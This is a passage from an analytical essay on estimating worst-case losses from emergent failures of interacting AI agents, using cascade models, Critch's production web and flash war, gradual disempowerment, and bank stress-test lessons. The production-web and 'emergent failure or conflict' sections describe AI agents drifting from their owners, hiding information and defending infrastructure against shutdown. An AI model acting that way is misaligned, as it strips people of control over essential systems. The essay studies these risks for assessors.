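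Links between agents could also save lives. If a port closed, agents at several companies could reroute medicine faster than people could by phone. As in Korkali and colleagues' simulations, the benefit depends on whether each company can keep working when a link fails. With agents, it also depends on whether each company can reject a bad instruction that arrives through a working link.

### Signs of dangerous coupling

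The branching model gives one way to define a dangerous level. Suppose each failure among payment agents causes, on average, 0.8 more failures in payments and 0.5 in food distribution, while each failure in food distribution causes 0.8 more there and *b* in payments. Each sector on its own has an *R* of 0.8, so its cascades die out. The combined system has an *R* of 0.8 + √(0.5 × *b*).

| Effect of food failures on payments (*b*) | Combined *R* | Average total from one payment failure |
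|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 17.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | Depends on the number of agents |

If failures travel only from payments to food, the combined *R* stays at 0.8. Adding a return link from food to payments with a *b* of just 0.08 creates a loop that raises it to 1. Regulators should therefore look for loops, including those that pass through several sectors, as well as the strongest single links.

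Such a weak link is hard to measure. If *b* is 0.1, 100 failures in food distribution will cause about ten in payments. But a count of ten is consistent with a true *b* anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. Certainty would require hundreds of cross-sector failures, so a cautious regulator would act before then.

Another possible sign is that cascades take longer to die out. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, the number of rounds is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from the threshold, so a system one percentage point above the threshold takes about twice as many rounds to settle as one four points above it. If failures that used to stop after spreading from payments to food began returning to payments several times, this would be a reason for alarm even if the total damage was still small. The exact relationship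 may not hold for real agents.

Repair also has a threshold. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) models a cascade during which people repair failed nodes next to the main working group. Above a critical probability of repair, the cascade stopped and the whole system recovered. The danger level therefore depends on repair as well as on the links, so a system can pass it when repair staff leave or when repairs come to depend on the agents that have failed.

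The most direct test is to disconnect several sectors from a shared provider at once. If a power company, a bank and a food distributor hold their drills on different days, each can rely on the other two and all three may pass. A joint drill would show whether the bank's backup needs the power company's agents, and whether the distributor can buy fuel while the bank is working by hand. If supplies would run out before a real repair was finished, the sectors' dependence on each other is already dangerous, even if no failure has ever spread between them.

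## How AI losses could exceed every precedent

The crises described so far all ended, but several researchers describe ways AI agents could cause harm that does not end, or that begins when there is far more to destroy. If they are right, the worst past crisis is a poor guide to the worst future one, however well an assessor corrects the historical record.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make faster decisions and take business from those that don't, so it spreads to nearly every industry. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until together they can produce everything they need without people. Customers get cheap goods and workers get generous payments, so it is hard to prove in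 court that the firms have harmed anyone. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for their basic needs and can't stop them. The firms keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

Critch calls this network of firms a production web and tells several versions of its story. They differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether banks fail to keep up with the firms or automate themselves, but they all end the same way. Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

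A bank run also continues whoever the depositors are, but it ends when the bank runs out of money. Competition between firms doesn't end this way, because other firms replace any that drop out. Suppose automated firms and firms run by people each start with half of a market, and the automated ones grow by 10% a year and the others by 5%. After 50 years, the firms run by people have 9% of the market. If a regulator closes one automated firm, its automated competitors take most of its customers. Critch therefore thinks people would have to reduce the competitive pressure as well as repair or shut down individual systems.

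### Whether loyal agents would prevent it

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the agents in this story are simply misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their owners don't share. A loyal agent could automate a company just as fast and compete just as hard, then give the profits to the shareholders. It would also warn the board if the whole industry was heading for disaster.

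Christiano also doubts that looking after people would cost a firm much. Suppose one small group reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimates that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share would fall by only about a third. Either way, the group would end up thousands of times richer than it began.

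Much therefore depends on how far human control slows a firm down. In the example of the two kinds of firm, human control halved the growth of the firms run by people. If it lowered their growth only from 10% to 9.6% a year, about the same proportion as in Christiano's example, they would still have 45% of the market after 50 years.

Critch replied that the underlying problem is a failure to bargain. Every board might prefer all companies to slow down and check their agents' decisions, but a board that does this alone falls behind. So each board tells its agent to skip the checks, even if the agent warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. The agent obeys throughout, but the owners end up with a company they didn't want. Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when an agent keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they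 really want.

Christiano's objection is convincing when applied to people who own the firms, but weaker for people who own nothing, because a loyal agent has no duty to share its owner's profits with them. Another commenter pointed out that even shareholders can lose, since a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where they live. Loyal agents would make a production web less likely, but they wouldn't rule it out.

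### The flash war

Critch also describes a catastrophe that could be over in hours. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with the country's full arsenal if the system detects an attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Adding human operators doesn't help if they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

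One commenter found it implausible that a government would irreversibly hand its nuclear weapons to a system so bad at foreseeing disaster. The commenter argued that an AI capable enough to be trusted with them should also be able to forecast the danger and warn its owners. Another commenter replied that leaders might trust the AI because it had done well at other tasks, and that once a war began, they might think they would lose the war if they took back control.

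The first commenter is probably right about a government that tests its systems carefully, but one careless government would be enough. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that retaliated automatically would have acted on the warning.

A flash war ends when the weapons are gone, but it could still exceed every precedent because those weapons might be enough to kill most of humanity. Past crises therefore bound the harm from a new one only if the new one has no greater capacity for destruction. A run on shares can destroy no more than the shares are worth, but connecting the same kind of agents to weapons removes that limit.

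### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a much slower loss of control, in which no agent needs to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers, whose pay has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumers, whose spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. People can also vote, strike and boycott, but those actions lose much of their force if companies and governments no longer need the people who take them.

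The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can ignore their citizens more easily.

Suppose a government spends $50 billion a year on a health service that keeps workers productive and so raises their total pay by $200 billion. If it taxes pay at 30%, it gets back $60 billion, so the service more than pays for itself. Now suppose AI agents take over most of the work, and the service raises pay by only $50 billion. The government gets back $15 billion and loses $35 billion a year. It may well keep the service because voters want it, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

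People could lose their influence while remaining comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or state payments, and GDP could rise throughout. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them, much like the Bengali labourers whose wages no longer bought enough rice. Those labourers' wages recovered within a year, but people might never regain their earnings if machines do their work better and more cheaply.

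Relying on one institution to correct another can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. Companies can also use their profits from automation to lobby against such taxes.

One reply is that institutions can outlast the need that created them. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, though it was already a democracy when it found oil. Governments also pay pensions to people who have stopped working. These examples count against the idea that a state abandons everyone it doesn't need. But Norway's voters, officials and soldiers are all people, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen if most officials and soldiers were machines.

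In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks it treats people as onlookers and pays little attention to resistance, open conflict or differences between countries. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so a loss of influence in one of them need not spread to the others. Predictions of disaster may also provoke people to prevent it.

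This makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely, but severe harm is still possible. Jedlička expects resistance could turn violent, and wars have killed far more people than market famines. He concedes that early revolts against machines often had only short-lived effects, and he warns that past societies' success in correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias. His criticism therefore weakens confident predictions of disempowerment more than it supports a low bound on the harm.

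### Harms that accumulate or interact

A catastrophe could also result from many problems that would each be survivable alone. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse people can't recover from.

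Whether repeated disruptions lead to collapse depends on how quickly society repairs the damage. Suppose a country can withstand a shock of 100 units, each disruption lowers this capacity by 8, and people restore 5 before the next one. After 20 disruptions the country can withstand only 40, so a shock of 50, which it could once have survived, overwhelms it. If people restored the full 8 each time, the country could withstand any number of such disruptions. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other research, so she describes a possible route to collapse but doesn't show how close any society is to it.

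*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. The harms worsen one another mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. For instance, unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that occupies the government, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people, protected by private hospitals and gated communities, might see little reason to act.

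Bales assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Catastrophe could still come about if a few people gained extreme power, if people handed most decisions to competing AI systems, or if a weakened society became easier for AI systems to take over.

Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, as engineers investigate ways a space mission could fail without predicting that it will. He concentrates on the harms and sets aside benefits such as better defences against cyberattacks. His argument is therefore not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Several of the harms, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, are deliberate and fall outside emergent failure, but they can still make an emergent failure worse by exhausting the people who would otherwise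 contain it.

### Failures that run down and failures that maintain themselves

The key question for the upper-bound argument is what happens after people interrupt a failure. Some failures end because they use up what sustains them or because people break the chain. Others replace what they use and recover after an interruption. A five-second pause helped end the fall in E-Minis in 2010, but the same pause in a production web would achieve nothing, because the competition would resume afterwards.

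A simple model shows why a single intervention may not be enough. Let *x* be the share of the economy that belongs to self-sufficient automated firms. These firms grow at a yearly rate *g* while they are rare, and governments close a fraction *c* of them each year. The share then changes by *gx*(1 − *x*) − *cx* a year and settles at 1 − *c*/*g*. If *g* is 30% and *c* is 10%, it settles at 67%. If an emergency campaign then halved the share to 33%, it would return to 60% in about 11 years. To eliminate the firms, governments would have to close more than 30% of them every year.

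A failure that sustains itself can also exceed past losses without any single year's loss setting a record. Suppose a financial crisis costs $1 trillion in its first year and half as much each year as the year before, for a total of about $2 trillion. Another failure costs $100 billion in its first year, and its yearly cost grows by 10% a year. Its total passes $2 trillion in the 12th year, when the yearly cost is still below $300 billion.

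Panics, blackouts and market famines are evidence about failures that eventually end. Historians usually list them as separate crises because each had a recognisable beginning and end, so a harm that continued indefinitely might not appear on the list. Adding more banking crises to the record would improve an estimate of the next one, but would not help much in estimating the harm from a production web.

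Some historical harms sustained themselves. The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three centuries, and its profits helped pay for further voyages. But it depended on sailors, overseers and buyers, and it ended after revolts, political campaigns and naval patrols. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the cruellest past systems relied on people, so people had some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They argue that destructive ideologies are limited in the same way, because they can't outlive all their followers. AI agents that could run factories, enforce rules and spread ideas without people would remove this limit.

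The historical record therefore gives some hope that people can end even a persistent harm, but only while the harm depends on their cooperation. The four scenarios differ most in whether the harm sustains itself and whether it continues to depend on people. A flash war eventually ends, but it may kill everyone first. A production web sustains itself and eventually no longer needs people. Gradual disempowerment could reach the same point, or it could stall while institutions still need human workers. Accumulating harms may each end but leave a society too weak to survive the next shock.

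### Emergent failure or conflict

It is debatable whether a failure still counts as emergent if the agents actively resist correction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, which fits the definition of an emergent failure. Christiano's objection suggests that the production web does not fit it, because agents that knowingly act against their owners are in conflict with them.

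Whether a hard-to-correct failure is emergent depends on what prevents people from correcting it. If agents obey their owners but the owners can't agree to stop, the failure is emergent. If agents hide information or defend their factories so that people can't switch them off, it has become a conflict with misaligned AI. An emergent failure could later turn into such a conflict, for instance by weakening society, which Bales argues would make it easier to take over.

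Classifying failures in which agents resist people as conflicts can lower the bound on harm from emergent failures without making anyone safer. Suppose that, in a given decade, the chance of a failure killing more than 10 million people is 0.5% for failures that run down and 2% for failures that maintain themselves. Suppose also that agents resist people in three quarters of the self-maintaining cases. The chance of an emergent failure that deadly is 2.5% if an assessor includes the cases with resistance, but 1% (0.5% + 0.5%) if the assessor excludes them as conflicts.

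Either figure can be correct, but a reader who sees only the 1% may think it covers every way a population of agents could kill 10 million people. An assessor who excludes conflicts should therefore separately estimate how often emergent failures would turn into conflicts. Past crises such as bank runs and blackouts can't supply that estimate, because in none of them did the failing system develop aims of its own.

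### Time, control and the number of conditions

There is a good case that people would stop a self-maintaining failure before it became permanent. Gradual disempowerment would take years, leaving time for elections, lawsuits and strikes. AI agents can't legally own property, and officials can freeze a company's accounts or cut off its electricity. One commenter on Critch's post argued that the United States, its allies and China together have enough power to force a slowdown. He noted that they already regulate companies and invade countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, but accepted that this could change if small countries or firms gained equally powerful AI.

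Having time before a catastrophe helps only if people act before switching off the agents becomes too expensive. Suppose that switching off an economy's agents would cost 1% of a year's output today, and that growing dependence raises this cost by 20% a year. If voters will accept a loss of at most 5%, they have just under nine years to act, even if the catastrophe is 40 years away. People have known about climate change for decades and still burn fossil fuels, partly because so much of the economy depends on them.

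Each scenario also needs several things to go wrong. For a production web to kill everyone, firms must automate almost completely, become self-sufficient, escape regulation, stop serving their owners and survive every attempt to shut them down. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be about 0.24%.

But they are probably not independent, because competition pushes towards several of them at once. If the first had a 30% chance and each of the others then had a 70% chance, the total would be about 7%, or 30 times as high. Critch's different versions of the story partly answer this objection by showing that the order of events and who automates first may not matter. The chances of different scenarios also add up, so the overall risk is higher than that of any single story.

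Nobody can settle these probabilities by counting past cases. Commenting in 2021, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more competing cultures would give up control of their technology until people became extinct. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and Critch's view changed a great deal in three years.

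Measuring how much institutions still need people would be more useful than making another such estimate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking the fraction of large companies' major decisions that AI systems make. An assessor could also ask whether automated firms could keep operating if people stopped working for them and buying from them. As long as they couldn't, people could still stop these firms, though doing so might mean going without essential goods.

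## Combining the steps into a stated bound

After counting past crises, correcting the counts and estimating the tail, an assessor still has to allow for the possibility that none of those crises is a good guide to AI agent failures. A production web, for example, does not resemble a bank panic or a blackout. A single formula can combine that possibility with the historical evidence.

### The mixture formula

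Suppose the assessor wants the chance that a loss exceeds some level *L* during a stated period. Let *w*₁ be the probability that the first reference class is the right guide, and *P*₁ the chance of a loss above *L* if it is. Define *w*₂ and *P*₂ in the same way for the second class, and so on. Let *w*₀ be the probability that no class applies, and *P*₀ the chance of a loss above *L* in that case. The weights add up to 100%, and

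chance of a loss above *L* = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*₀*P*₀

In an invented example, a single historical class gives a 0.01% chance of exceeding *L*. The assessor assigns a 5% probability to no class applying, and a 20% chance of exceeding *L* in that case. The total is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the historical figure, and 99% of it comes from the last term. More data on past crises would barely lower the total, since even a historical chance of zero would leave it at 1%.

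History matters much more at lower levels of loss. If the chance of exceeding some smaller *L* is 30% under the historical class and 50% if no class applies, the total is 31%, and the last term contributes only 2.5 percentage points of that. As *L* grows, the historical probability shrinks along the fitted tail. *P*₀ should shrink too, but nobody has data to show how fast.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. The probability a report gives for a catastrophe assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

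Serious errors are common enough to make this a practical problem. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar criticism of a physicist who spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ from another collider.

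A flawed argument could also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate probabilities, but if the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be lower by at most one in a billion.

*w*₀ and *P*₀ are guesses, but leaving out the last term amounts to guessing that it is zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to use rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

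Someone who doesn't want to guess *P*₀ can instead work out how low it must be to give a chosen total. In the invented example, a total of 0.1% requires *P*₀ to be at most 1.8%. A reader can then ask for an argument that the chance is that low when past crises are no guide.

A second argument for the bound can reduce *w*₀ if it is independent of the first. If one argument has a 5% chance of failing and the other 10%, the chance that both fail is only 0.5%. But if both arguments assume that people can still intervene, both could fail for the same reason.

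### A worked case

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, AI agents do most of the wholesale trading and book most of the freight. Every figure in this example is invented.

The assessor measures harm in excess deaths and asks how likely it is that an emergent failure in the next ten years will kill more than 50,000 people, or 0.1% of the population. The count covers two years from the start of the failure, because deaths can continue after markets recover, as they did in Bengal. Lost output and irreversible harm need separate bounds.

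These agents could fail as financial markets and software do, or they could cut people off from essentials. Before looking up any death tolls, the assessor therefore puts 60% on financial crises and outages and 30% on market famines and economic collapses. The other 10% covers the possibility that no class applies, split equally between failures unlike any past crisis and people losing the ability to intervene.

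The record of financial crises and outages contains 40 cases from comparable countries. The worst killed the equivalent of 1,000 people in a country this size, and the assessor estimates that it would have killed 2,000 without a rescue. The assessor uses the higher figure because agents may act too fast for a rescue.

Of the 25 famines and collapses, 20 have usable death tolls, and three of those 20 killed more than 0.1% of the population. The share for all 25 is therefore between 12% and 32%, depending on the five unknown cases, and the assessor uses 20%. A comparable country has a 1% chance per decade of such a crisis.

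The next step is to account for the tail. A financial crisis or outage would have to be 25 times as deadly as the worst on record to kill 50,000 people. With a tail exponent of 2, one record-breaking crisis in 625 would be that bad. If the country expects two crises in ten years, the record rule gives a 0.008% chance of one that deadly. For famines and collapses, the record already includes cases above the threshold, so the assessor can multiply 1% by 20% to get 0.2%.

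Finally, the assessor adjusts for agents being faster and more alike than people by assuming that this doubles both the number of crises and the deaths in each. The chance for financial crises and outages rises eightfold, to 0.064%. For famines and collapses, the chance of a crisis doubles to 2%. With a tail exponent of 1, the share above the threshold also doubles, to 40%, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is 0.8%. If no class applies, the assessor puts the chance at 10%.

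| Guide to agent failures | Weight | Chance of more than 50,000 deaths | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crises and outages | 60% | 0.064% | 0.04% |
| Famines and collapses | 30% | 0.8% | 0.24% |
| No class applies | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.28% |

An assessor who had used only financial crises and outages, without adjusting for agents, would have reported 0.008%, which is 160 times lower.

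If people are sure to keep the ability to intervene, the weight on no class applying falls to 5 parts in 95 and the total to 0.8%. The assessor could therefore state the bound like this:

> Over the next ten years, there is about a 1.3% chance that an emergent failure of AI agents will kill more than 50,000 people in this country within two years of its start. The chance is about 0.8% if people can still switch the agents off and deliver at least half of the usual food and medicine within three days. Both figures exclude deliberate attacks and agents that resist shutdown. They rest mainly on judgement and no longer apply if agents take over another essential service.

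### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the total of 1.3% changes when the assessor varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 50,000 deaths if no class applies | 2% to 40% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| Weight on no class applying | 2% to 30% | 0.5% to 3.2% |
| Division of the other 90% | All on financial crises and outages, or all on famines and collapses | 1.1% to 1.7% |
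| Effect of agents on deaths per crisis | None to fourfold | 1.1% to 1.6% |
| Tail exponent for financial crises and outages | 3 to 1 | 1.2% to 1.7% |
| Effect of agents on the number of crises | None to fourfold | 1.1% to 1.6% |
| Famines and collapses with unknown death tolls | None or all above the threshold | 1.2% to 1.4% |

The two judgements about the case where no historical class applies affect the total most, followed by the choice of class. This order depends partly on how wide a range the assessor tries for each assumption. But the five unknown death tolls could change the total by only about a tenth in either direction, and historians might need years to establish them. A drill to test whether people could take over from the agents would probably be more useful.

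The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) warns that varying one assumption at a time can hide how assumptions interact. If the weight on no class applying is 30% and the chance in that case is 40%, the total is 12%, compared with 4.3% and 3.2% when each change is made alone.

Readers can also test the bound against smaller failures, as Ord and colleagues recommend for any estimate of catastrophic risk. The worked case implies four financial crises or outages in ten years. If these events are independent, the chance of six or more in the first three years is about 0.15%. Six or more in that time would therefore be a strong reason to revise the bound, even if nobody had died.

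### What banks learned about stress tests

Banks have long estimated losses worse than any they have seen. In a stress test, a bank calculates how much it would lose in a severe but plausible crisis. Before 2008, many banks used past market crises as their scenarios. The Basel Committee found that the losses in these "severe" tests were typically no more than one quarter's earnings. Past crises held no information about the risks of new products, and banks underestimated how far their reactions to one another would amplify the losses.

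The banks' risk models had similar problems. In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs reported price moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, notes that under a normal distribution even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in 13.7 billion years. He says the simpler explanation is that the model was wrong. In the mixture formula, the possibility of a wrong model would have accounted for nearly all of the risk.

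Relying on recent data made the error worse. British regulators required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year recession. In the 25 years before 2007, the largest fall in GDP was 1.4%, but the long-run record suggested 3.8%. Haldane also calculated that insurers relying on data from the calm decade before the crisis would have underpriced protection against falling British share prices. The price would have been about 45% too low for protection against any fall, and nearly 90% too low for protection that paid out only after shares had halved.

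Better statistics would not have fixed the banks' incentives. At a meeting with regulators before the crisis, one banker explained that staff had no reason to show managers a severe test, because in a crisis that bad they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. A company that wants permission to use more agents has a similar reason to choose mild scenarios.

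In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and works out what could cause it. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran one in 2026, asking 110 banks to each describe a geopolitical crisis that would lower their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the banks described a wide variety of crises, including wars, sanctions and cyberattacks. Many planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if every bank takes them at once.

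Reverse tests can still depend on history. The ECB, for example, based its three-point target on losses in past crises. They also don't provide a probability. For AI agents, they are useful for finding the conditions that a bound depends on. Suppose that 500,000 people in the country above would die without a daily medicine, and that pharmacies hold ten days' supply. The assessor would ask what could cut off a tenth of these patients for more than ten days, and whether people could deliver the medicine by hand.

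In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI agents reacting to similar information could make markets more volatile, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank also plans to include advanced AI in its 2027 stress test. The test covers cyber incidents and disrupted services, so it may miss a cascade in which every agent works as its owner intended.

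### Written scenarios and insurers' estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of events that have never happened. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency publishes the results, and the process starts again with a new scenario.

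The proposal builds on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, set off at a particular street corner in Atlanta in a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had happened, but the details gave the insurers a specific event to price.

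Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If underwriters expect a failure that costs $40 billion to happen once in 200 years, it adds $200 million to the average yearly loss. Someone who relies on the historical record and has a 25% chance of thinking of this failure unprompted would leave out $150 million of that on average.

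Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters can also correct exaggeration, since underwriters may find it easier to call a frightening scenario very unlikely if they didn't write it. But they can't check their estimates against real losses until the event happens. The writers may also favour scenarios that are dramatic or that resemble past events.

The mathematical model assumes that catastrophes arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real ones can cluster and spread between sectors, but they think the model can accommodate this. The model also assumes that losses have a finite average, which would be false if the tail were very heavy, unless the assessor capped the tail. Most importantly, the estimate omits events that the assessor did not imagine. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident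 about what they have not considered.

The method would therefore help an assessor estimate the last term of the mixture formula, but it couldn't replace that term. In the worked case, the term contributed 1%. Suppose writers describe eight failures unlike any past crisis, each of which would kill more than 50,000 people, and underwriters give each a 0.1% chance per decade. Together these account for about 0.8%. That leaves only 0.2% for failures nobody has thought of, so the assessor should probably raise the 1%.

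### Signs of an unsound bound

A reader should distrust a claimed bound if:

- It has no measure of harm, period or probability, as in "no worse than 2008".
- The assessor chose the reference class after seeing the death tolls, or doesn't report what the excluded classes would imply.
- The bound equals the worst loss on record, with no margin for a new record.
- The losses come from crises in which a rescue worked, but nobody has shown that a rescue would work on agents.
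- The calculation treats agents as independent although they share models, data or selling rules, which put a floor under their combined risk.
- The probability is tiny and the assessor has not allowed for the argument being wrong.
- The bound depends on people taking over, but nobody has switched the agents off to see whether they can.
- The people who chose the scenarios would profit from a low figure, and no independent team has tried to prove them wrong.
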